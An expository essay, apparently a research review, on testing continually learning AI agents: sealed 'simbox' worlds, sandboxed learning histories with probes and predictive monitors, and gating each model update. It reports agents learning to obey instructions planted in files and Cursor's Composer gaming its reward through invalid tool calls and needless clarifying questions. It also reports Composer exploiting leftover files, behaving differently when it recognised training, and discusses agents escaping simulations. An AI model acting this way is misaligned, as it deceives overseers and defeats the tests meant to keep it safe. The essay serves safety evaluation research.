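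The upbringings in the simbox and in reality are much less alike. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AGI, objects that the same training procedure could produce aligned agents in the simbox and misaligned ones in reality because the two worlds differ in many ways. This could happen even if the code works correctly and no agent pretends to be aligned.

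Cannell's account of learning gives this objection some support. He considers the environment an agent learns from the most important influence on what it becomes, ahead of its architecture. He also writes that matching instincts to learned concepts depends on early experience staying close to what the design expects. In one known failure, a young animal imprints on the wrong thing. Similarly, if an agent learns to care about others by watching bodies and faces in a fantasy village, but after release mostly meets people as lines of text, the crude detector might never respond to them.

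The most direct evidence on whether similar upbringings produce similar characters comes from agents with stored memory and fixed weights. Wang and colleagues' agent learned to obey planted instructions when the user praised it for carrying out a task in a file, but not when the user criticised it for doing so. The two sets of conversations would have looked almost identical to anyone choosing an upbringing. The result shows that developers have to judge how similar two upbringings are by what the update rule responds to, which they may not know in advance. It doesn't refute Cannell, because these agents had no built-in mechanism for caring about others.

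### Covering enough worlds

Cannell proposes to handle the differences between simulated worlds and the real one by covering enough scenarios. The aim is a mechanism that makes an agent care about whoever is around it, so that the same design would serve elves if raised among elves and people if raised among people. If a design succeeds with many kinds of neighbours in many kinds of worlds, it should also work in ours. Cannell argues that the physics of the simulation matters little, because intelligence doesn't depend on any particular physics.

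In a reply that Byrnes prints alongside the objection, Cannell adds that growing up in the year 2000 rather than the year 0 seems to have had little effect on how aligned people are with one another. Any useful mechanism for AI should be at least as robust. The human case is decent evidence that a robust design is possible, but a developer needs to know whether a particular new design is robust. Human instincts were also tested in real environments for a very long time. And people in those two periods treated slaves and foreigners quite differently, so upbringing evidently affects whom people care about, even if the capacity to care stays the same.

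Selecting the best designs makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 designs. Ten would produce good agents in any world, and all ten pass. Of the other 990, 2% produce agents that are good in the simbox but not in reality, so about 20 of those pass too. About two thirds of the designs that pass are therefore bad. Raising more agents of each design in the same world would not help, because agents from the 20 bad designs do behave well there.

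Testing in varied worlds helps, but only with weaknesses that some simulated world can expose. If twenty bad designs pass in the first world and a second, quite different world exposes half of them, ten remain, and a third might leave five. But every simbox leaves out computers, so a design that fails when its agents learn about computers will pass in all of them. Covering enough scenarios therefore answers the objection for differences that a developer can vary, such as the number of neighbours or how they communicate, but not for those that secrecy requires, such as the absence of computers.

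Byrnes concludes that the test's value depends on what the developer already understands. A developer with a specific theory of why a design should work, and how it might fail, can build simulated worlds that test for those failures. A developer who tries designs until one passes has little reason to trust the result outside the simbox. Cannell replies that developers may want the theory but usually settle for tinkering, which has driven most progress in deep learning. Byrnes thinks Cannell's plan contains more theory than this reply suggests, and strongly favours building simboxes now as an extra layer of protection.

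### What the agents must not know

The secrecy leaves the agents little chance of breaking out of the computer, since they know nothing about computers, and no reason to behave well for the testers, since they don't suspect a test. Cannell would remove even the words for computing and simulation. The essay compares the agents to a genius born in a village around 400 BCE, who might at best become a philosopher like Plato but would more likely become a farmer.

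Religion could also spoil the test. An agent that believes a god will reward kindness after death may be kind to earn that reward, and the developer would mistake this for altruism. Cannell therefore wants worlds without divine judgement, or with gods who judge something unrelated, and considers this a larger design problem than escape.

*A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier* (2023), a shorter case for the same kind of test, drafts a scripture about a god who checks on the world about once every 500 years, never interferes and offers no afterlife. It also proposes tripwires that pause the simulation, for example if an agent kills a character or its computation suddenly jumps, which might mean that it has built a computer from materials in the game.

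These precautions make the simulated life less like a real one. A small, poor world is easier to control, but it mainly shows how an agent treats its neighbours. To see how the agent treats foreigners, or what it would do with a planet's resources, the developer has to build a bigger world and give the agent more to work with. Magic can replace some of the missing technology. Cannell suggests using spells that kill a city or raise the dead as analogies for weapons and for uploading minds.

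No spell in a simulated world can fully stand in for an agent learning that it is a program that people can copy, edit and switch off. Byrnes describes the step from not having the concept of computation to having it as "fraught with danger", hard to reason about and risky to try out even in a simbox. Knowing that it can copy itself might change what an agent counts as its own survival, or which beings it counts as others. Under Cannell's plan, an agent raised in the real world would learn all this while growing up, but the related agents tested in simboxes would not have.

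This problem is harder for the 2023 proposal, because developers would release the agent they had tested. The proposal is explicitly meant to cover AI that keeps learning after release, and one of the first things such an agent would learn is that its whole life had been a deception and that its makers had ended many earlier agents. The proposal lists revenge as a possible failure. As a precaution, it suggests having human-controlled characters lie to agents in the simbox, insult them and terminate some of them, to see whether the rest stay aligned once they are stronger than the humans.

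That would test whether an agent forgives bad treatment by its neighbours, but not how it reacts to learning that they were never what they seemed. One reader of the proposal asks how a compassionate person raised to value the people of one world would respond to being taken out into the world that had simulated it. Cannell concedes that the treatment might be very cruel and could be a serious wrong if the agents can suffer, but would at least store every agent of moral worth so that someone could revive it later.

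### The price of a childhood

Cannell estimates that simboxes could add very little to the cost of development. If a developer needs *N* training runs to find a good design, it can do them all in simboxes and then train the final agent in the real world, for a total of *N* + 1. Cannell estimates that a human-scale upbringing of 30 years would take about 10²⁵ operations (10¹⁶ per second for 10⁹ seconds).

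This assumes that a simulated world teaches as well as the real one. Training text for language models is cheap to obtain because people have already written an enormous amount, but nearly all of it is unsuitable for a simbox. The 2023 proposal lists a shortage of suitable text as a way the project could fail. It suggests paying people to write a new library with the help of language models, and having three other people check each text for references to our world. Because this is expensive, it recommends a few very large simboxes, perhaps three.

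To shorten training time, Cannell proposes running 100 copies of one mind in 100 parallel worlds and pooling what they learn, so that each learns almost 100 times as fast. Thirty years of experience would then take about four months. But the pooled copies share one learning history, so they count as only one trial. Showing that a failure rate is below about 1% requires 300 trials without a failure, which would mean 300 separate upbringings, or 3 × 10²⁷ operations for one design. The result would apply only to the simulated worlds.

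Memory creates the same conflict between running many agents and learning much from them. Cannell estimated in 2022 that a cluster of 1,000 graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 agents at once, but only if they shared most of their skills, concepts and memories. Testers would learn little from these near-copies about how much individuals of the same design can differ. Cannell also warns that too much sharing would produce a hive mind.

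### Agents that have already read the internet

The proposal does not fit today's agents as it stands. A simbox depends on keeping its agents ignorant of computers, simulations and AI safety tests, but today's models have already learned about all three from human text. A model trained on thousands of fantasy stories would also probably recognise an offer of supreme magical power as fiction or as a test. Cannell thought transformers, the networks behind these models, were unlikely to lead to AGI in their 2022 form. Since then, developers have built their most capable agents on language models trained on human text. To use a simbox as intended, a developer would have to start again with a model that had never seen ordinary text.

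Even the simplest simbox has a related weakness. If a language model narrates the world, its training data includes everything that the agents must not learn, and a single sentence of narration could reveal it to them.

The idea of testing a design still applies. For an agent with stored memory, the design is the trained model plus the software that writes and reads its notes, and a developer can run many copies of it through different work histories. One premise is easier to defend here, because copies of a released model share all their training and differ only in what happens afterwards, whereas Cannell's agents would differ from the start. But because the simulation is no longer secret, good behaviour in it may partly reflect the agent's awareness of being tested.

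### Small worlds

Simple versions of these ideas don't require a simulated civilisation. Cannell cites a 2021 paper by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques on agents that learn altruistic behaviour without an external reward. Cannell says it shows, in simple environments, that an agent can learn to increase another agent's options. However, the agents did not have to learn a complex model of the world and find other agents' interests within it, which Cannell considers the central difficulty. The result supports the choice of goal, but it is not evidence that a character formed in one world will also form in another.

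A gridworld, a small simulated board on which agents move from square to square, would be enough to test that separately. Suppose a learning agent shares the board with a weaker creature that needs food and a guard that can remove the agent for stealing it. The board also contains a sword that makes the guard harmless. The researcher measures how often the agent takes the creature's food before and after it finds the sword. An agent that held back only because it feared the guard should start stealing once it has the sword.

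The researcher then builds a second board, with different rules and a different-looking creature, and compares three groups. The first group grows up and takes the test on the first board. The second has the same code but grows up on the second board, as in Cannell's plan. The third grows up on the first board and then moves to the second while still learning, as in the 2023 proposal. If the first two groups behave alike but the third starts stealing after the move, the design carries over to the new board but the individual's learned habits do not. If the agents that grew up on the second board steal and the others don't, the researcher has reproduced Byrnes's objection on a small scale.

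Repeating this with many designs would show how often a good score on one board predicts a good score on another. A developer would need to know that rate before relying on a simbox. Even a high rate on small boards would not show what happens when an agent learns that it is a program.

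## Testing whole learning histories instead of single versions

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a more direct test for today's agents. The developer starts many copies of the agent it intends to release and lets each one learn through a long series of simulated sessions. They accept that testing a learning system after every change would be ideal, but this is infeasible when the system changes often and differently for each user. Instead, they want developers to map the kinds of behaviour that copies can develop and how often they do so, and to learn to forecast how a particular copy's behaviour will change.

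### Learn, pause, probe, resume

The procedure has six steps:

1. The tester starts many copies of the agent from the same checkpoint.
2. Each copy works through its own series of sessions with learning switched on, as it would after release.
3. At regular intervals, the tester saves the copy's state and switches off its learning.
4. The paused copy goes through a set of probes.
5. The tester restores the saved state, switches learning back on and continues the sessions.
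6. The tester plots each copy's results over time.

The probes measure both what a copy can do and what it tends to do. One might ask it to exploit a security flaw in a practice system, while another might give it a chance to delete files without permission. Pacchiardi and colleagues call the combined results a behavioural profile and compare it to the personality traits psychologists use to summarise a person without listing everything that has happened to them. A profile leaves out particular facts and permissions, so two copies can have identical scores even if only one has a customer's password in its notes. The tester therefore has to check separately what each copy has stored and what it can access.

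How to pause an agent depends on how it learns. If it stores notes in memory, the tester can give it a read-only copy of them before probing it, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did. If it updates its weights, the tester stops the training and probes the current checkpoint. Either way, each probe should start from the saved state so that the agent can't learn from earlier probes.

### Where the experience comes from

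Pacchiardi and colleagues want the sandbox to supply experience in three ways. The evaluators can write it in advance, simulated users can produce it by reacting to the agent, or the agent can choose it.

A script gives the tester the most control. The tester can give every copy the same tasks in the same order, and can write a sequence meant to corrupt the agent. But a script can't react to what the agent does, so if the agent books the wrong flight in session three, the scripted user in session four still behaves as though the trip went well.

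Simulated users do react, but they may not stay in character for long. *To Align Long, Plan Short* (2026) compared real students with language models playing students in two learning environments. The real students' individual profiles became easier to recognise as an exercise went on. When the model chose each simulated student's actions one at a time, the profile became no easier to recognise, or accuracy in recognising it fell towards chance. Having the model plan a whole stretch of the exercise at once largely fixed this. Without such planning, a tester who assigns a hurried user to one copy of an agent and a careful user to another could find that, by session 40, both copies are dealing with much the same user.

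An agent may choose its own experience by deciding which file to open, which tool to try or what to practise. Two copies with the same assignment can then learn different things, and neither the tester nor a simulated user controls the difference. An agent's behaviour can also depend on the other agents around it. In *Emergence World* (2026), a continuously running simulation with many agents, the same models behaved differently in a mixed population than among copies of themselves.

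The feedback can come from a fixed rule (such as a program that checks whether the task is done), a simulated person, or the agent's own reflection on its performance. It also varies in detail. *Learning on the Job* (2026) distinguishes feedback that only confirms the outcome from a correction that gives the right sequence of actions after a failure. In real use, a customer might confirm that a problem is solved, while an expert reviewing the case might provide the correction. Wang and colleagues' agent became less safe or stayed safe depending on what the user praised, so a test plan has to specify the mix of feedback as carefully as the tasks.

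### A test plan with 160 copies

The following plan is an illustration with invented numbers. The agent is an office assistant that has fixed weights and writes notes for itself. Each copy works through 60 sessions, one per simulated workday, with ten tasks in each. The tester pauses it after sessions 1, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60 and runs 100 probes each time.

| Group | Copies | Experience | What the comparison shows |
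|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 100 | Simulated users of four types, 25 copies each: careful, hurried, always pleased, quick to complain | How behaviour changes over time and with the type of user |
| No memory | 20 | The same users, but the tester clears the notes after each session | Whether trouble during the sessions comes from learning or from harder tasks |
| Identical script | 20 | The same tasks and replies in the same order | How far copies diverge by chance alone |
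| Adversary | 20 | Until session 40, a user tries to teach the agent to skip confirmations; ordinary use follows | How much effort corrupting the agent takes, and whether the damage lasts |

The tester should look at each copy's results as well as the averages. Suppose a fresh copy fails three probes out of 100. After 60 sessions, 90 of the 100 ordinary copies still fail three, but the other ten fail 30. The average rises only to 5.7 failures, which looks like a slight loss of safety, although a tenth of the copies now fail ten times as often. If all ten worked for users who were always pleased, that is a likely cause.

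Saved states help the tester find the exact note that caused a failure. The tester can restore a copy of the agent that failed, delete one note at a time and repeat the failed probes. *DriftGuard* (2026) uses a similar method to build a detector of harmful memories. It replays an agent's actions with one retrieved memory changed and compares the results.

A test of a single version might run the same 100 probes ten times each on a fresh copy, for a total of 1,000 runs. The plan starts with those runs and adds 96,000 tasks and 96,000 probes, which makes about 193 times as many runs. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough guide to how long this would take. In the team's sandbox at Apple, a history of 346 rounds of work took a median of 5.9 hours, or about a minute per round. At that speed, the single-version test would take about 17 machine-hours and the plan about 3,200.

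With enough machines, the single-version test could finish in minutes. The plan takes at least ten hours because each copy must do its 600 tasks in order, though the probes can run on saved states in the meantime. That is still far less than the 12 weeks the tasks would take in an office. The language models that play the users and judge the results add to the cost, which can limit even modest studies. *Learning on the Job* left out one of its three conditions for its more capable model because of cost. Agents that learn through their weights would need much more computing because each copy must be trained separately.

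If all 100 ordinary copies stay safe, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of such histories go wrong. For any one type of user, with 25 copies, the limit is about 11%. These results would be reassuring about a problem that affects most copies, but not sufficient for a product with millions of users.

### What researchers have built since May 2026

Several new sandboxes and benchmarks contain parts of this design. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), which tests personal assistants, is one of the closest among those that measure safety. The agent works for a fictional user whose emails, finances, health records and other data fill 89 files. Its weights stay fixed, but it can rewrite its standing instructions, its memory procedures or its tools, depending on the test. In each of the 48 sequences, the agent can learn from five ordinary tasks, then takes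 five safety tests with learning switched off. A matched agent that never learned takes the same tests. The learning agent sees whether it has completed a task but never sees its safety scores.

Across three models, the learning agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and the matched agents failed none. These figures are a poor measure of how often learning causes harm, because a search procedure rewrote the tasks to find cases where only the learning agent failed. A better measure is the failure rate across all the candidate tasks the search produced, which was 32% for the learning agents (1,105 of 3,435 attempts) and 24% for the matched agents (833). Only the learning agent failed in 514 cases, and only the matched agent failed in 242. Learning therefore made failures more common, but a tester who saw one learning agent fail where its matched agent succeeded could easily blame learning for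 a chance event.

In a typical failure, an agent treated a lesson from one task as a rule for all tasks. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. Learning also raised agents' completion rate on safety-test tasks from 36% to 47%. But a history of five learning tasks is very short, and Das and colleagues acknowledge that the histories they found may not be representative.

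Jung and colleagues' sandbox is better suited to long histories. It runs existing agents such as Claude Code without changing them, and a simulated clock skips nights and other idle periods, so 40 calendar days fit into six hours. It can also save and restore an agent together with its memory. So far, Jung and colleagues have used it to measure ability, not safety. They compared ten models in ten combinations of agent software and memory, and no combination was best for every model. Testers therefore need to evaluate the model, software and memory together.

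*ContinualDrive* (2026) tests successive weight updates to systems that plan a car's route through traffic. It scores each update against the starting checkpoint and counts the cases that got worse. It also repeats the training with different random numbers. Without these repeats, a tester can't tell whether a change came from the order of the experiences or from random variation in training.

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark that ends once an agent has written one memory and acted on it, which is too early to show whether a repaired problem comes back. *DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking agents that serve clients over long periods, but has no dataset or results yet. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' longer histories included regular safety probes, but came from a fixed record, so no user reacted to what the agent did. None of these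 projects combines long histories, users who react and regular safety probes.

### Forecasting where a copy is heading

The histories from a sandbox can also serve as training data. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose predictive monitors, which are models that forecast a copy's later behaviour from its current state and the experience it is about to have. In the illustrative plan, each copy is measured seven times, including once before it starts. Any measurement can be the starting point for predicting any later one, which gives 21 pairs per copy and 3,360 in total. However, these pairs overlap heavily and come from only 160 histories.

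After release, the developer would run the monitor on copies in use and step in when a forecast looked bad. The monitor's probabilities have to be reliable. If it assigns a 10% risk to each of 1,000 copies, about 100 should go wrong. It should also flag copies that are becoming harder to predict or that someone seems to be manipulating. Long-range forecasts are harder than short ones because the agent's behaviour affects its later experience.

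The one existing example that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite concerns learning within a session. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, filled a model's context with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant had answered yes-or-no questions as, for example, a psychopath would. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same way. They treat each exchange as evidence about which character the model should play, with later exchanges counting for less. After *N* exchanges, the log odds of an answer in character are

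*b* + *γN*^(1 − *α*)

where *b* reflects the model's initial tendency, *γ* the strength of the evidence and *α* how quickly its effect diminishes. With invented values of *b* = −4, *γ* = 0.5 and *α* = 0.5, the probability is 12% after 16 exchanges, 50% after 64 and 82% after 121. A tester who stopped at 16 would see a mostly well-behaved model, but the formula shows where it will change.

Bigelow and colleagues also pushed the model towards or away from the character by altering its internal activity, which shifts the log odds in proportion to the strength of the push. The formula's predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98, and its predicted turning points correlated with the real ones at 0.97. The researchers tested it on push strengths they had left out when fitting it, but did not use the start of a history to forecast the rest. The models were also small, every exchange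 pointed towards the same character, and the formula describes average behaviour. The result shows that a sudden change can follow a simple rule, but gives little reason to expect such a rule for an assistant with six months of varied notes.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether fine-tuning a model on a given dataset would make it worse in a particular way, such as more deceptive. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour. Their forecaster combines four signals: how often the misbehaviour appeared in other runs, how prone the model already is to it, how consistently the data encourages bad behaviour, and how broadly it does so. A language model reads the data to estimate the last two. They then tested the forecaster on datasets it had not seen and on models stronger than those it had learned from.

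It reached an AUROC of 0.80, meaning it ranked a harmful case above a harmless one four times out of five. Leading language models that read a sample of the data and guessed scored between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. A developer who trains on users' feedback could use such a forecast to screen each batch. However, each forecast covered a single round of training on 1,000 examples and predicted only the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. When the researchers used the signals to remove suspicious examples from real training data, the resulting models did better on those questions, but it was unclear whether they also did better in open conversations with Petri.

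Other monitors look only a short way ahead. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built one that examines the memories an agent has just retrieved and predicts, before the agent answers, whether they will lead to a violation. It caught 97% of violations at the simulated medical practice and 98% at the registrar's office. Judging from its other scores, about half of its alarms were false at the practice and about six in ten at the registrar's office. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains a model to predict, from one run of a reasoning model, how consistently that reasoning model will answer if asked again, but the reasoning model doesn't learn. None of these monitors uses a learning agent's current notes or weights to predict what it will do weeks later.

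### When small differences grow

A monitor can work only if similar copies with similar experience go on to behave similarly. In a chaotic system they don't. If two copies start with a small difference *δ*, the difference after *t* sessions is roughly

*δ* × *e*^(*λt*)

where *λ*, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast differences grow. If *λ* is positive, forecasts fail after a certain time even if the forecaster knows the update rule perfectly. Suppose differences double with every session. After 20 sessions they are about a million times as large. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten sessions. Weather forecasts have the same problem, although the physics is well understood.

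Pacchiardi and colleagues think chaos is plausible at all three levels of learning, because the operations that mix tokens, manage memories and update weights are complicated and nonlinear. Randomness in the agent doesn't remove the problem. The people around the agent could steady its behaviour or make it more erratic.

Some evidence comes from language models that don't learn between sessions. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) traces unpredictable output to tiny rounding errors that grow as they pass through a model's layers. In *Chaos in reason* (2026), two nearly identical runs of a reasoning model stay close while they produce the same tokens and diverge quickly once a single token differs. Neither result shows how fast small differences would grow in an agent over weeks of use. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), nobody has measured the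 growth exponent even for text generation.

Copies can also differ in wording without differing in safety, as when two copies refuse the same request in completely different words. If only the details are chaotic, a tester who runs many copies can still estimate how many will become unsafe, even without knowing which ones. The identical-script group in the illustrative plan would help show whether this is the case. If its 20 copies wrote different notes but got similar probe results, the chaos would matter little for safety. If some became dangerous and others didn't, it would be very hard to forecast the safety of an individual copy.

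### When copies settle in different places

The other obstacle makes it harder to map possible behaviour. An attractor is a condition that a system moves towards and then stays in, like a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If there are several bowls, the starting point and any pushes along the way determine which one the marble ends up in. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a Hopfield network, a simple neural network that stores several patterns and settles into one of them depending on its input. Someone who always starts it near the same pattern learns nothing about the others.

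An agent with stored memory could behave similarly because the notes it reads affect the notes it writes. Suppose one copy of a customer-service agent writes that checking a claim prevents mistakes. It checks the next claim, catches a mistake and strengthens the note. Another copy learns the same rule about refunds and ratings as Shao and colleagues' agent, and every high rating strengthens it. Both habits sustain themselves, but the second is harder to correct because users like refunds. If the simulated users in a sandbox never reward an unreasonable refund, testers would see only the careful copies.

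*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that conversations between copies of the same model ended in a region typical of that model, even with different roles or random seeds. This shows that models can have stable habits, but not that one model has several, some safe and some unsafe. The method in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) could help to find out. It feeds a model's output back to it as input, inserts different amounts of other text, and examines how firmly the model stays in its pattern. A tester could similarly change an agent's notes by different amounts to see how large a change permanently alters the agent's habits.

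Chaos and multiple attractors can occur separately or together, but both are easier to demonstrate than to rule out. A single pair of nearly identical copies that keep moving apart shows that small differences can grow, at least in that part of the system's range. A single history that ends in a new stable habit shows that another attractor exists. To rule out both, a tester would need to know something about every state the agent could reach, and a finite set of histories covers only some of them. The boundary between safe and unsafe starting points may also be so intricate that every safe starting point in the sample has an unsafe one right next to it.

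Testing a sample of learning histories protects less against attacks than against failures in ordinary use. Suppose one history in 10,000 ends in an unsafe habit. A test of 300 histories has a 97% chance of missing it, and about 100 of a million users would have an unsafe copy. But if the simulated experience resembles real use, a test that finds no unsafe habits still shows that they develop in fewer than about 1% of histories. This bound doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker can search for a sequence of inputs that the sandbox left out. The resulting habit may persist long after the attack ends.

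### Hopes and objections

Pacchiardi and colleagues think developers can avoid both obstacles. Evaluators can start testing now how serious the obstacles are for a given system, using agents that learn within a session or through stored memory. Developers could then use the evidence to choose ways of learning that are easier to predict. The researchers admit that nothing obliges developers to do so, and they leave regulation to later work.

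Pacchiardi and colleagues also answer several objections, including that existing monitoring, such as filters on an agent's output, is enough. They reply that filters remain useful for clearly harmful output but may miss new abilities and tendencies or catch them too late. Das and colleagues' results support both sides. Their monitor, which reads an agent's reasoning before the agent acts, caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It prevented about 90% of the harm when an agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 55% when the agent had changed its tools, because the reasoning could look harmless while the tool was faulty. Ordinary monitoring can therefore catch a good deal, but this monitor had learned from examples of agents that had already changed, which a developer can get only by letting agents learn in a test.

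A related objection is that developers already map possible behaviour when they attack a model with difficult prompts or fine-tune it to see what it could become. But these methods leave out information about how people will use the system. Deliberate fine-tuning shows how far someone can push a model, but not how far or how often ordinary work will push it. Wang and colleagues' agent became unsafe after 12 friendly conversations, which a tester looking for attacks would have had little reason to try. OpenAI's simulations with real conversations improve on these methods, but they stop after one reply, before the agent can learn anything.

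Some people argue that testing agents thoroughly before release is already impossible because users can build new agents around any model. Pacchiardi and colleagues say this is compatible with their position, since testing learning histories would be part of testing such agents. Their reply leaves out the amount of testing this would require. Under the illustrative plan, testing all 100 combinations of model, software and memory that Jung and colleagues compared would take more than 19 million runs. Developers would have to concentrate on the most common combinations and leave testing the rest to whoever builds them.

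Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that perhaps no general-purpose learning system can avoid chaos and multiple attractors, and say only evidence can settle the question. This is a good reason to run the tests, but it doesn't make a good result more likely. A finite set of tests can't prove that these problems are absent, so the evidence could more easily confirm the pessimistic view for a particular system than refute it.

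The last objection is that older research on machines that learn one task after another already solves this problem by running all the tests after every step. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that this is impossible for general-purpose systems that learn separately for each user. They are right about an assistant with hundreds of millions of users, each with their own memories. The reply is much weaker for an agent that learns centrally, such as Cursor's Composer, because its developer can test every checkpoint before anyone uses it.

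## Retesting each update before it takes effect

A developer who can test every checkpoint can require each proposed update to pass the test before it takes effect. The update rule produces a changed copy of the agent. The developer turns off the copy's learning and tests it while the old version keeps running. If the copy does well enough, it replaces the old version. Otherwise, the developer discards it before anyone uses it. The developer doesn't have to predict the experience behind an update, because the test takes place after the agent has had that experience.

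The idea is older than language-model agents. Researchers in automated planning wanted learning to change an agent in predictable ways, and in particular wanted the agent to keep solving every problem it could solve before. The "sandbox learning protocol" tried to ensure this by separating learning from use, which doesn't suit an agent that has to apply what it learns almost immediately. Such an agent needs an incremental protocol, but when the planning program Blackbox used one to learn rules for guiding its search, it solved far fewer problems.

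Many of today's agents are in the same position. If a user corrects an office assistant at 9:00, it should apply the correction by 9:05, which leaves no time for a long test. For agents with stored memory, developers can quickly check each new note, with a check like the one Mao and colleagues added to their skill-writing agents, but this covers much less than a long test. A thorough gate fits best where one model learns centrally through its weights and users can wait a few hours for the next version.

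### A new checkpoint every five hours

Cursor retested each update to Composer, a coding model that it updated from users' responses as often as every five hours. Each update drew on billions of tokens, and the new version could still be worse in unexpected ways, so Cursor ran it through a suite of tests that included the company's own benchmark, CursorBench. Cursor deployed the new version only if the tests showed no significant loss of ability. Frequent updates help training, Jackson and colleagues explain, because training works best when the model that learns from the data is nearly the same as the model that produced it. With older data, training is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

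Cursor measured the benefit of its updated Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one. With the new version, a 2.28% larger share of the agent's edits stayed in the code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and waiting time was 10.3% shorter.

None of these figures concerns safety, and neither does the gate as Jackson and colleagues describe it. They present the suite as a way to catch regressions and mention no test of whether a new checkpoint would write malware or follow instructions planted in a file. A checkpoint that had become more likely to do either could pass as long as it still wrote good code.

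Composer also learned two ways to protect its reward without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands a model issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task, which kept the failure from counting against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad outcomes.

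The second case was subtler. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never made it worthwhile to stop asking, and without a correction the editing rate would have collapsed. Jackson and colleagues say they caught this through monitoring and changed the reward function, but they don't say how they found the broken tool calls.

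They argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because people trying to finish their work notice it, whereas in a simulation the model just gets a higher score. This is plausible for tricks that annoy users, like needless questions, but much less so for changes that users enjoy or never see. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, for example, the user was pleased with an agent that was learning to obey any document it read.

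Cursor also found later cases through monitoring. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes tricks the model learned before release, while training on artificial tasks. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of a function that the exercise had deleted. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface. A further weakness of a gate that runs in an artificial environment is that the model may recognize the environment as fake. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes do this, and that it behaves differently in training than in production.

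It is unclear whether the five-hour cycle continues. Cursor didn't mention learning from live use in this way when it announced Composer 2.5 in May 2026 or its next model, Grok 4.5, in July. SpaceX acquired Cursor in August, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), and the product was renamed at the end of November, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

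### How small risks add up

A developer who releases a checkpoint every five hours releases about 1,750 a year. Suppose that each time, there is a 0.1% chance that the update is harmful and gets through the gate. This would be the case if one proposed update in 50 were harmful and the gate caught 95% of those. The chance of at least one harmful release in a year is then

1 − 0.999¹⁷⁵⁰ ≈ 83%

To keep the yearly chance of a harmful update to 1%, the chance per update has to be below about one in 175,000. The developer can't establish a rate that low from a good record, because *n* trials without a failure only show that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. It would need about 525,000 updates without a harmful one, which would take 300 years.

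This calculation treats the updates as independent. Failures may cluster, because a gate that cannot detect one kind of harm will miss it each time the update rule produces it. For the same average failure rate, clustering raises the chance of a year with no harmful releases and also the chance of a year with many. The developer can return to an earlier checkpoint after noticing a problem, but by then people will have used the harmful one.

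Harm can also build up gradually over many updates. Suppose each checkpoint refuses harmful requests 0.01 percentage points less often than the one before. No practical test would detect a single step, but after a year and 1,750 updates, the refusal rate would be 17.5 points lower. Every update would pass a test that compares it only with the previous checkpoint.

Comparing candidates with the original version solves that problem but can miss the loss of what an agent has since learned, as Ma and Wu (2026) show in *When Validation Stops Learning*. If the agent's success rate on a skill starts at 30%, rises to 90% and then falls to 26%, the agent has lost everything it learned but is still within five points of where it started. Ma and Wu instead update the reference version for each skill. A newly admitted version becomes the reference only if tests show it is at least as good as the old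 reference, so the standard can rise but not fall.

### Why sorting safe from unsafe gets harder

Can any gate keep the total risk limited while letting an agent improve for ever? Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies this for agents that learn through their weights. At step *n*, let *δ*ₙ be the probability that the gate admits an update if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) the probability that it admits the update if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions:

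- The sum *δ*₁ + *δ*₂ + *δ*₃ + … must stay finite.
- The sum TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … must grow without limit.

The first leaves a chance that the gate never admits an unsafe update. The second excludes gates that stay safe by refusing everything.

A constant error rate breaks the first condition however small it is, because the sum keeps growing. The gate therefore has to become stricter over time. Scrivens proves that this is very costly for a gate that works as a classifier, which measures some features of the updated agent and admits it if they look safe. The proof assumes that safe and unsafe updates overlap, so that any range of measurements a safe update might produce could also come from an unsafe one. The gate can then reduce its false admissions only by refusing some measurements that safe updates produce too. Specifically,

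TPRₙ ≤ *C* × *δ*ₙ^*β*

where *C* and *β* depend on the overlap and *β* is less than 1. If *δ*ₙ shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*², for example, the gate will admit only a finite number of safe updates, and the agent eventually stops improving.

The proof doesn't cover every way in which *δ*ₙ could shrink. If it shrinks only just fast enough for the sum to stay finite, a classifier might meet both conditions. A second result avoids this gap by limiting what a classifier can do in a fixed number of updates. Suppose the measurements of safe and unsafe updates follow two bell curves whose centres are *Δ* standard deviations apart. If the developer allows *N* updates and a total risk *B* (the sum of all the *δ*ₙ), the gate can on average admit at most

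*N* × Φ(Φ⁻¹(*B*/*N*) + *Δ*)

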